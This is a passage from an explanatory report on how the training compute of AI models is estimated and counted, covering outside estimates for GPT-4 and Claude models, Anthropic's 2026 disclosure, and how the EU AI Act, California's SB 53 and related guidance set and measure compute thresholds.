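The energy per operation and the overhead were unknown, so the researcher fitted them to two thirds of the workloads and tested the fit on the remaining third, repeating this with 200 random splits.

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Simple formula with power, memory activity and data traffic | 15.1% |
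| Simple formula with power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network with all three signals | 10.4% |

The simple formula was more accurate when given less information. The extra signals helped a neural network somewhat, but estimates from power draw alone were nearly as accurate. An inspector might therefore get useful estimates from electricity meters, which are easier to install than equipment that monitors traffic between chips.

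The 10.4% error can't be compared directly with the average factor of 1.4 between the two standard methods, because the two figures measure different things. The researcher could calibrate the formula on the same machine, using workloads with known operation counts, which an inspector at a real data centre might not be able to do. The 10.4% figure is also a median, so half of the errors were larger, and the simple formula was off by more than 20% for many workloads.

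The test also used only two chips, both several generations old, and all the training used 16-bit numbers. Leading models train on tens of thousands of newer chips, in data centers that also use electricity for cooling, networking and idle chips. An 8-bit multiplication takes less energy than a 16-bit one, so a formula calibrated on 16-bit training would undercount the operations in 8-bit training unless the inspector knew about the change.

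### Models whose developers publish almost nothing

For most leading models, nobody outside the company has access to the training code, the model's design or the power readings. Outsiders estimate compute from whatever is public, such as the size of a cluster, and assume typical values for the rest.

Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. Leading models usually train for two to four months at 20 to 60% utilisation. With the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, the lowest of these values give

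25,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 60 days × 86,400 × 0.20 ≈ 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and the highest give 4.9 × 10²⁵. The range spans a factor of six and includes the EU's threshold, even though the calculation treats the number and type of chips as certain. A better guess at utilisation or training time would narrow it considerably, which is why leaked details of a single run can matter so much.

When the type of chip is unknown, Epoch AI's 2022 guide uses the average peak speed of the chips in that year's papers. For 16-bit arithmetic in 2021, this average was 366 teraFLOP/s. If the developer had used V100s, which have a peak speed of 125 teraFLOP/s, the estimate would be almost three times too high.

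More recently, Epoch AI has also estimated how much computing power each large developer uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that chip ownership doesn't reliably indicate use, because some developers rent their chips and others get a share of a parent company's. For example, Google rents some of its computing power to Anthropic, so Epoch AI doesn't count that part for Google DeepMind. The estimates cover research as well as running models for customers, so they can show roughly how large a training run a company could do, but not the size of the runs it actually did.

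Cost is another starting point. In March 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick added a correction to an article after hearing from Anthropic, as Willison (2025) reported. Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Suppose the cost was $30 million and an H100 cost $2 an hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s. That would pay for 15 million chip-hours, and at 40% utilisation the total would be

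15 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or about a fifth of 10²⁶. The result is rough, because "a few tens of millions" could easily mean $20 million or $50 million, and it isn't clear which expenses Anthropic included. But it would take a very large error to bring the total up to 10²⁶.

Comparison with similar models is less reliable. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores work only if models with similar scores took similar amounts of compute. This assumption can fail, as it may for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.5. On Anthropic's index of capabilities, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article on Kaplan's post. Yet GPT-4.5 had the lower pre-training loss, 0.876 compared with 0.902. A lower loss often comes from more pre-training compute, so ranking the two models' pre-training compute by their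 scores could well give the wrong order. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of o3's higher score. It also takes compute, but the amount can't be worked out from the score.

### An estimate for Claude Opus 4, before and after a correction

Nesov estimated that pre-training the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then revised the figure to less than 10²⁶, which shows how these guesses depend on each other. The inputs in the table come from Nesov's comments in backslashN's discussion. The other values follow from the standard formulas, assuming 40% utilisation.

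| | Original guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| **Total from 6ND (FLOP)** | **3.0 × 10²⁶** | **0.73 × 10²⁶** |
| Chips | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training time needed | 89 days | 85 days |

The two methods agree in both columns. With the original guesses, 50,000 chips would have needed about three months, a normal length for a large training run, to do 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the revised guesses, half as many chips at half the speed would have done a quarter of the operations in about the same time. Both sets of guesses are plausible, so checking that the methods agree couldn't have shown that the first set was wrong. The 23 pairs that Erben and colleagues compared are different because the developers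 had published the inputs.

Even the number of parameters was inferred from the cost of running the model. A larger model needs more computation for every token it produces. If outsiders know a company's price per token and its approximate profit margin, they can work out what a token costs to produce, and from that how large the model could be. But they also have to guess how efficiently the company's chips run the finished model. Nesov had assumed 60 to 70% of the chips' maximum speed and now thinks 40% may be closer. At the lower efficiency each operation costs more, so the same cost per token implies a smaller model.

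### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases "considerably less". McCandlish repeated this on X and added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing such figures would hurt Anthropic competitively but considered the matter important enough to justify it.

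backslashN reports that McCandlish clarified in a later post that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. This widens the gap between the disclosure and Nesov's original estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which covered only pre-training. The revised estimate of 0.73 × 10²⁶ FLOP leaves some room in the disclosed figure for the later stages. If post-training took 20% of the total, the share Erben and colleagues cite for DeepSeek-R1, the total would be about 0.91 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

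It is less clear how Anthropic treated computation outside the training run. 机器之心 describes the figure as the compute of a single training run and lists experiments and synthetic data separately, as other things that need a lot of compute. The article also puts reinforcement learning on that list, which is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's clarification. If a Claude model learned partly from the outputs of a larger one, the total might not include the larger model's training. Some outside estimates could then be too high for the model itself but closer to the compute used for the whole project.

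The word "most" also allows exceptions, which could be the models people care about most. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. On this reading, the models below 10²⁶ include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. Anthropic said that some of the models below 10²⁶ had advanced the state of the art, but it gave only an upper limit and didn't name the models, so the total for any particular model can't be determined from its statement.

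The disclosure is still valuable evidence about outside estimates because the company has records that nobody else can see. It also points in the same direction as the correction about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The disclosure supports the company's own proposal for a 10²⁵ threshold, but McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, which makes it harder to dismiss the statement as self-serving.

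There are at least two plausible reasons why the estimates were too high. First, outsiders may have assumed that a company with a huge cluster uses most of it for one training run. Kaplan says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it can go into experiments that never become part of a released model. Second, McCandlish believes that Anthropic gets more out of its training compute than its competitors do, while conceding that the company can't see their data. If so, estimates based on competitors' models with similar abilities would be too high for Claude, but the same methods might be more accurate for other companies, and dividing every published estimate by three or four would be a mistake.

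Errors in compute estimates carry over into forecasts. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The projection relied on past compute estimates and on growth of 4.6 times a year in the compute of the largest training runs. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not count towards the 30. This makes the lower end of the range more plausible, but doesn't refute the projection on its own, because the projection covers all developers.

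Scores may become an even worse guide to compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it didn't limit the pace of its own research. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN worried that this would undermine proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because a dangerous model might not need a large cluster.

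Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov supposed that training Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and that newer methods make training about three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. Both inputs are guesses, and Anthropic had just shown that guesses of this kind are unreliable.

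Nesov also lowered a forecast for the large model whose pre-training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. This was another fourfold reduction, from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

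## What laws and guidance say about measuring

A developer whose model is close to a legal threshold for training compute has to settle on a number and act on it, whereas an outside analyst who overestimates the compute fourfold can post a correction. The laws that set the thresholds give almost no instructions for calculating that number. The practical advice comes from two non-binding documents, the European Commission's guidelines and a brief from an industry body.

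| Text | Threshold | Position in December 2026 | Rule for measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | applies, with fines since August 2026 | none in the article that sets the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | applies since January 2026 | none |
| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ operations | signed, due to apply from January 2027 | none |
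| South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree | 10²⁶ FLOP | applies since January 2026 | none in the Act itself |
| Commission guidelines | 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models | advisory, but the basis for EU enforcement | any method accurate to within 30% |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | none of its own | voluntary | either standard method, with shortcuts that change the total by less than 5% |

### What the laws count

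The current text of the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

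Article 3(67) of the Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The word "assignment" is odd because in programming it means storing a value. If storing each new running total also counted as an operation, the toy layer's forward pass would take 18 operations instead of 12, and a model usually counted at 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be counted at 1.05 × 10²⁵. The Commission's formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, leaves assignments out, which settles the question in practice, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it in law.

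California's SB 53 applies to models designed for general use and trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Because it includes integer operations, the law covers models trained with whole-number arithmetic, which a literal reading of the EU text would leave out. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

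Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained such a model or started to, but most of the law's duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. A company can take its revenue from its accounts, but the law prescribes no method, margin of error or reporting format for the compute test.

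Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, which would put them outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. The company would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above that threshold.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a requirement that the computation cost more than $100 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, it would cost $70 million, so the number format could determine whether the same total met the cost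 requirement. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

South Korea's Act imposes safety duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold set by presidential decree. The threshold is easier to change in a decree than it would be in a statute.

The US rule on AI diffusion, from January 2025, used the same figure for export controls. It would have required licences to export the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before most of it was due to apply.

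### Pressure to change the thresholds

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the EU's AI Act in 2026, did not change the compute threshold. The AI Act Service Desk marks the passages that the omnibus changed, and it marks none in Article 51, which sets the threshold.

The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), citing an internal note, reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi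 expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months.

The concern in Europe seems to be that the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations now covers too many models. Anthropic thinks California's threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some capable ones. Both could be right, since California's threshold is ten times higher.

Exceeding the EU threshold now also has more serious consequences. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models already on the EU market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

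The California Department of Technology reviews the state's law each year and can recommend changes, but the legislature has to make them. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comments until 1 June 2026. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a November 2026 press release from the Governor of California, proposes baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature adopted these recommendations, companies below 10²⁶ FLOP would have some duties too, and an error in the count would matter less.

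### The eight models behind 10²³

The AI Act gives no compute figure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) says only that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data in a certain way, should count as sufficiently general. The European Commission's guidelines give developers an easier test, under which a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission prefers compute to separate limits on parameters and data because compute combines both in one number.

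Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's consultation draft had suggested 10²² FLOP. The Commission explains that academic groups and non-profits had trained several of its earlier example models with less than 10²³ FLOP, purely for research. It dropped these models as unrepresentative and based the final guidelines on eight models that it doesn't name.

The table gives the Commission's estimates, along with the range that its own 30% margin would allow.

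| Model | Parameters (billions) | Estimate (10²³ FLOP) | Range with a 30% margin | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 0.75 | 0.53–0.98 | no |
| B (images) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70–1.30 | unclear |
| C | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.91–1.69 | unclear |
| D | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.12–2.08 | yes |
| E | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.59–4.81 | yes |
| F | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.26–2.34 | yes |
| G | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.05–1.95 | yes |
| H | 1.0 | 6.5 | 4.55–8.45 | yes |

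Model A has the most parameters but the lowest total compute, because it trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens. Model C has less than a sixth as many parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens. A limit on parameters alone would therefore work badly. The 10²³ figure is a round number near the bottom of a small sample, and at least one estimate in that sample, the one for Model H, is doubtful.

This probably does little harm, since the Commission treats the 10²³ figure as indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it generates text and passes the compute test. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can be general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

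Another compute test applies to companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's FAQ, they take on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The test compares two estimates, and both can be wrong. If each is accurate to within 30%, a modification reported as using 30% of the original's compute could have used anywhere from 16% to 56%.

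### What a 30% margin allows

The guidelines let a developer use any method, provided that the estimate is, in the developer's "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer should also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. A reported total of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be as low as

0.7 × 8 × 10²⁴ = 5.6 × 10²⁴

or as high as

1.3 × 8 × 10²⁴ = 1.04 × 10²⁵

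and the upper end is over the systemic-risk threshold. The same is true of any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. On the other side, a figure between 10²⁵ and about 1.43 × 10²⁵ could belong to a model that is really below the threshold.

Whether a developer has to notify the Commission depends on its estimate, not on the range around it. A developer that calculates 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has to notify, even though the true total could be 8.4 × 10²⁴. One that calculates 8 × 10²⁴ doesn't, but it has to keep monitoring its compute use.

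Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, it leaves more room for overstating than for understating. If the true total is 10²⁵ FLOP, any report from 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.43 × 10²⁵ is within the margin, so the highest acceptable report is 1.86 times the lowest. If a developer uses both methods and the two totals differ by more than this factor, at least one of them is outside the margin. The average difference that Erben and colleagues found, a factor of 1.4, is below this limit, but the largest difference among their 23 pairs is above it.

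The 30% margin is fairly strict for hardware-based estimates. Even if the chip-hours and peak speed are exactly right, Epoch AI's default utilisation of 30% meets the margin only if the true figure is between 21% and 39%. The Commission's own examples use 50%, which meets it only if the true figure is between 35% and 65%. That range just includes the 37% average implied for Llama 3.1 405B but not the 18% for Beam. Once training has started, a developer has its own logs and shouldn't need a default, but the margin is harder to meet beforehand.

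A developer could also exploit the margin by choosing assumptions that lower its estimate. If the true total were 1.2 × 10²⁵, an estimate of 9.3 × 10²⁴ would be within 30% and would avoid notification. The "best judgement" standard rules out doing this on purpose, but intent would be difficult to prove. The better safeguard is the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models have to keep, which covers computational resources and energy consumption and which the EU's AI Office can request. Free and open-source models may be exempt from this requirement if they don't pose systemic risk. An open-source developer that estimated its total at just below 10²⁵ might therefore have no legal duty to keep the records that would reveal a mistake.

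### A 5% limit on shortcuts

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. This limit applies to operations that a developer knowingly leaves out, such as those for embeddings, normalisation or choosing between experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's margin is six times as wide, but it covers the error in the whole estimate, including errors that the developer doesn't know about.

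A total can meet the Commission's rule but fail the Forum's, or the reverse. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives a total about 7% below the count that includes attention. That is well within the Commission's margin but too large an omission for the Forum. Conversely, a developer could count every operation in its plan for a run and then train on 40% more text than planned. Its original estimate would then be outside the Commission's margin.

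The Forum considers both standard methods valid. It calls the design-based method more precise and often preferable, and suggests that developers might start with the hardware-based one to find out which models need a closer look. It describes the hardware-based method as multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak speed, and doesn't mention utilisation. For Llama 3.1 405B, that calculation would give about 2.7 times the design-based count.

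That omission makes the formula a poor estimate but a useful upper limit, because chips can't exceed their peak speed. If chip-days multiplied by the right peak speed come to less than the threshold, the developer doesn't need a more precise figure. If the result is higher, the developer needs either the utilisation or a count of operations based on the model's design.

### Why developers need an estimate before training

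A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of knowing that it will. Developers usually know before the model reaches the threshold, because large training runs take a lot of planning and they reserve the chips well in advance. The guidelines therefore ask developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins.

Waiting for the threshold would give regulators very little warning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and running at 40% of that peak, reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. Over the following two weeks, it would perform almost 5 × 10²⁵ more.

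The design-based method suits an estimate at this stage because the developer has already chosen the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The guidelines also allow a hardware-based forecast, using the expected number of chips, training time and utilisation. Utilisation is the least reliable of these, since a new cluster may run much less efficiently than expected. For reinforcement learning, though, a hardware-based forecast can be the better choice, because the developer knows how much chip time it has set aside but can't know in advance how many tokens the model's attempts will contain.

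Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 150 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text, then run 30 days of reinforcement learning on 4,000 H100s at an expected utilisation of 20%.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 150 × 10⁹ × 10 × 10¹² | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 4,000 × 30 × 86,400 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.20 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

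Pre-training alone stays below the threshold, but the planned total exceeds it, so the developer should notify the Commission within two weeks of making the estimate. If pre-training took 26 days, the running total would pass 10²⁵ on about day 41. A two-week deadline counted from that day would end on about day 55, one day before training ends.

The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describe how the developer arrived at it. With a 30% margin, the true total could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the second digit adds little information about it, though it is still useful for checking the arithmetic.

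The compute total can still matter after notification. A developer may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and shouldn't count as a systemic risk. The Commission will then consider how far the total exceeds the threshold, along with benchmark results and other evidence. The developer has to comply with the rules while the Commission decides. If the developer never notified the Commission, the Commission can classify the model as a systemic risk and fine the developer.

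SB 53 has no comparable notification duty, but applying it also requires a forecast. Its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started to train a frontier model, and when a run begins, only the planned total compute can show whether the model will qualify.

Developers also have to keep the estimate up to date after release. The Commission treats any further training by the same provider as part of the same model and expects developers to monitor compute over the model's whole life. A model released at 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP would pass the threshold with its third update if each update took another 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

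Developers often make many versions of one base model, and several may exceed a threshold. To limit the number of reports, the Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting only the best of these versions in each period, for example every six months. The developer can judge which is best by benchmarks or its own evaluation. The best version isn't necessarily the one that took the most compute, so a developer with versions at 1.1 and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could follow this advice and report only the smaller figure.

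## Which computation belongs to a model's total

Two developers with perfect records who count operations in exactly the same way can still report totals several times apart, because they may include different computation. A model's total may or may not include the computation used to generate its practice answers, some of which it later trains on, to run other models that produce its training data or grade its work, and to develop versions that are later abandoned.

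Four published documents offer rules for which computation to count: the Frontier Model Forum's brief, the study by Erben and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025). *Practical Principles* was written for lawmakers in general, without a particular law in mind.

### Four sets of rules

Erben and colleagues count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model. In unclear cases, they count computation that either updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. The Commission has a wider principle, that developers should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, but it lists exceptions. Casper and colleagues have the broadest rule and count all computation the developer used in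 developing the final system. The Forum has no general principle, only rules for a few specific activities.

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission (systemic risk) | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | no rule | count | not named, but the general principle covers them | count |
| Synthetic data, including discarded samples | no rule | leave out if reusable | count if private, leave out if public | count, unless free and open |
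| Training a teacher for distillation | no rule | leave out | leave out | count |
| Training a reward model | no rule | leave out, unless the two models train each other | leave out | count |
| Discarded branches | leave out | leave out | leave out | count |
| Merged models | count every part if they train further together | count a shared base once, then add the rest | count every part | count, unless free and open |
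| Safety-only training | no rule | count | not named, but all parameter updates count | leave out |
| Recomputation | leave out | the 6ND formula leaves it out | leave out | count |

The Commission's column applies to models that pose or may pose systemic risk. For all other general-purpose models, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as the computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. A developer therefore compares the narrower total with the 10²³ FLOP threshold and the wider total, cumulative training compute, with the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

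The guidelines give no reason for having two definitions. There are probably two because the wider one comes from a recital of the AI Act, which mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, while the Commission devised the 10²³ test itself. The narrow definition also spares small developers some record-keeping. A model that took 0.9 × 10²³ FLOP for parameter updates and 0.3 × 10²³ FLOP to generate private synthetic data is below the 10²³ threshold, because generating data doesn't count towards it.

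The narrow definition is less clear about rollouts. Erben and colleagues count rollouts under a rule with nearly the same wording, "directly contributing to parameter updates". The Commission gives no examples, so a developer could reasonably read its definition either way.

### One project, four totals

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 100 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. Some of the text is synthetic and comes from a larger private model, the teacher, which has 300 billion active parameters and took 20 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The teacher wrote 3 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept a tenth. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter, so the synthetic data took

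2 × 300 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model generates 4 trillion tokens of rollouts (attempts at various tasks), and a simple program scores them. This takes 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then trains the model on 1 trillion of those tokens, at the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which takes another 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The developer also abandoned one version of the model after training it on 2.5 trillion tokens. Repeating the whole forward pass to save memory in pre-training added a third to the operations.

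| Activity (10²⁴ FLOP) | Amount | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, rollouts | 0.8 | no rule | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Private synthetic data | 1.8 | no rule | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Training the teacher | 20 | no rule | 0 | 0 | 20 |
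| Discarded branch | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Recomputation | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| **Total** | | **7.8** | **8.6** | **10.4** | **34.3** |

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10 in these units. Two of the model's four totals are below the threshold and two are above it, and the highest is 4.4 times the lowest. Better measurement would not narrow that gap, because all four columns use the same figures for each activity.

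The Forum's 7.8 is a minimum. It covers only parameter updates and rests on the assumption that anything the brief doesn't mention is excluded. A developer who included everything unmentioned would get 30.4, so the brief leaves unclear whether this model is above the threshold.

Erben and colleagues' total could also come out lower. They would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. Reinforcement learning is 16% of the 8.6 here, so the developer could report pre-training alone, at 7.2. They chose 20% because their two estimation methods differ by about that much on average. But unlike measurement errors, which can go in either direction, omissions always lower the total. Under this rule, a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be reported at just under 10²⁵.

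Which activities count also affects when a developer must notify the European Commission. The Commission's draft *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) asked developers to estimate only their pre-training compute before the main run. This developer would have estimated 7.2 × 10²⁴ and had nothing to report yet. The final guidelines require the advance estimate to cover the cumulative total, so the same developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of making the estimate.

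### Rollouts and the growing share of reinforcement learning

None of the four documents argues for leaving rollouts out of the total. Erben and colleagues count them because a rollout depends on what the model can do at that moment. A rollout that teaches the current model something may be useless for training a different one.

The main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP. Training on the resulting move took only about 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only parameter updates would have missed 99.8% of the operations, even though the program couldn't have learned anything without the games.

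Language models have been far from that ratio. For DeepSeek-R1, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute budget went to post-training. Epoch AI puts the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version of the same model, at one fifth of its base model's pre-training compute, or 17% of the two stages combined. That was enough to raise the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

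The treatment of rollouts matters more if that share keeps rising, and research from 2026 is divided on whether it will. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied how best to split a fixed budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and found that the best share for reinforcement learning grew with model size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. Splits close to the best one gave similar results, but the upward trend held. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) used a simplified mathematical model of training, in which the best share for reinforcement learning first rose with the total budget and then fell. Pre-training always got the largest part.

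Neither result is much evidence about leading models, which have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as the ones in the experiment. If the trend in the experiment continued, reinforcement learning would make up well over a quarter of the total, but the mathematical model is a good reason not to assume that the trend will continue.

The best public record of a real project is *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which measures the chip-hours and energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter model took 1.12 million chip-hours through the first stage of fine-tuning. Its later post-training, almost all of it reinforcement learning, took another 97,000, or about 8% of the total. Rollouts, the model's attempts at problems, averaged more than 10,000 tokens each,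 and generating them used 87% of the energy in this last stage.

These percentages can't be used as shares of FLOP. The model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens of rollouts, so the updates took

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 18.7 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

Generating the same tokens once would take a third as many operations as training on them, or 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. By this count, rollouts were only a quarter of the operations in reinforcement learning, despite using nearly all the energy. At full speed, the chips could have performed about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 97,000 hours, so their utilisation was around 1.4%. Even if the model generated ten tokens for every one it trained on, utilisation would have been below 5%.

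The figure is so low partly because a model writes one token at a time, and the chips have to read its parameters from memory again at each step. Morrison and colleagues also found that the chips assigned to training were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts.

Reinforcement learning probably accounted for 1% or less of Olmo 3's total operations. A developer who estimated this stage from chip-hours and assumed 20% utilisation would get about 7 × 10²² FLOP, fourteen times the design-based count. The hardware-based method is convenient for forecasting reinforcement learning compute, but it needs a utilisation figure measured during that stage. Using a pre-training figure could put the estimate over a threshold when the model's actual total is far below it.

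### Synthetic data and the samples nobody uses

Erben and colleagues' total for the invented project differs from the Commission's because they leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data, while the Commission counts it. They treat text written by a model much like text written by a person. Anyone can train on model-written text, it doesn't update the model's parameters by itself, and an inspector would find it hard to tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, let alone which model. Erben and colleagues also don't want the total to depend on whether a company generates its data or buys it. They admit that their rule fits badly with the AI Act, whose recital lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

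The Commission's guidelines follow the recital and include the forward passes that generate all private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten.

This rule determines whether the invented project's model exceeds the threshold. The developer kept a tenth of the generated text, which took 0.18 × 10²⁴ FLOP to produce. If only that tenth counted, the Commission's total would be 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, but the discarded samples also count and bring the total above it.

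The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data because, it reasons, a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. The exception makes sense for text found on the web but, read literally, it also covers synthetic data that the developer itself has published. The developer in the example could release its 3 trillion tokens before training, subtract 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP from its total and report 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same model.

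Casper and colleagues anticipated this kind of move. They too would exempt free and open resources, partly because records of their origins are often poor and partly because everyone can already use them. But they suggest regulators might still count anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

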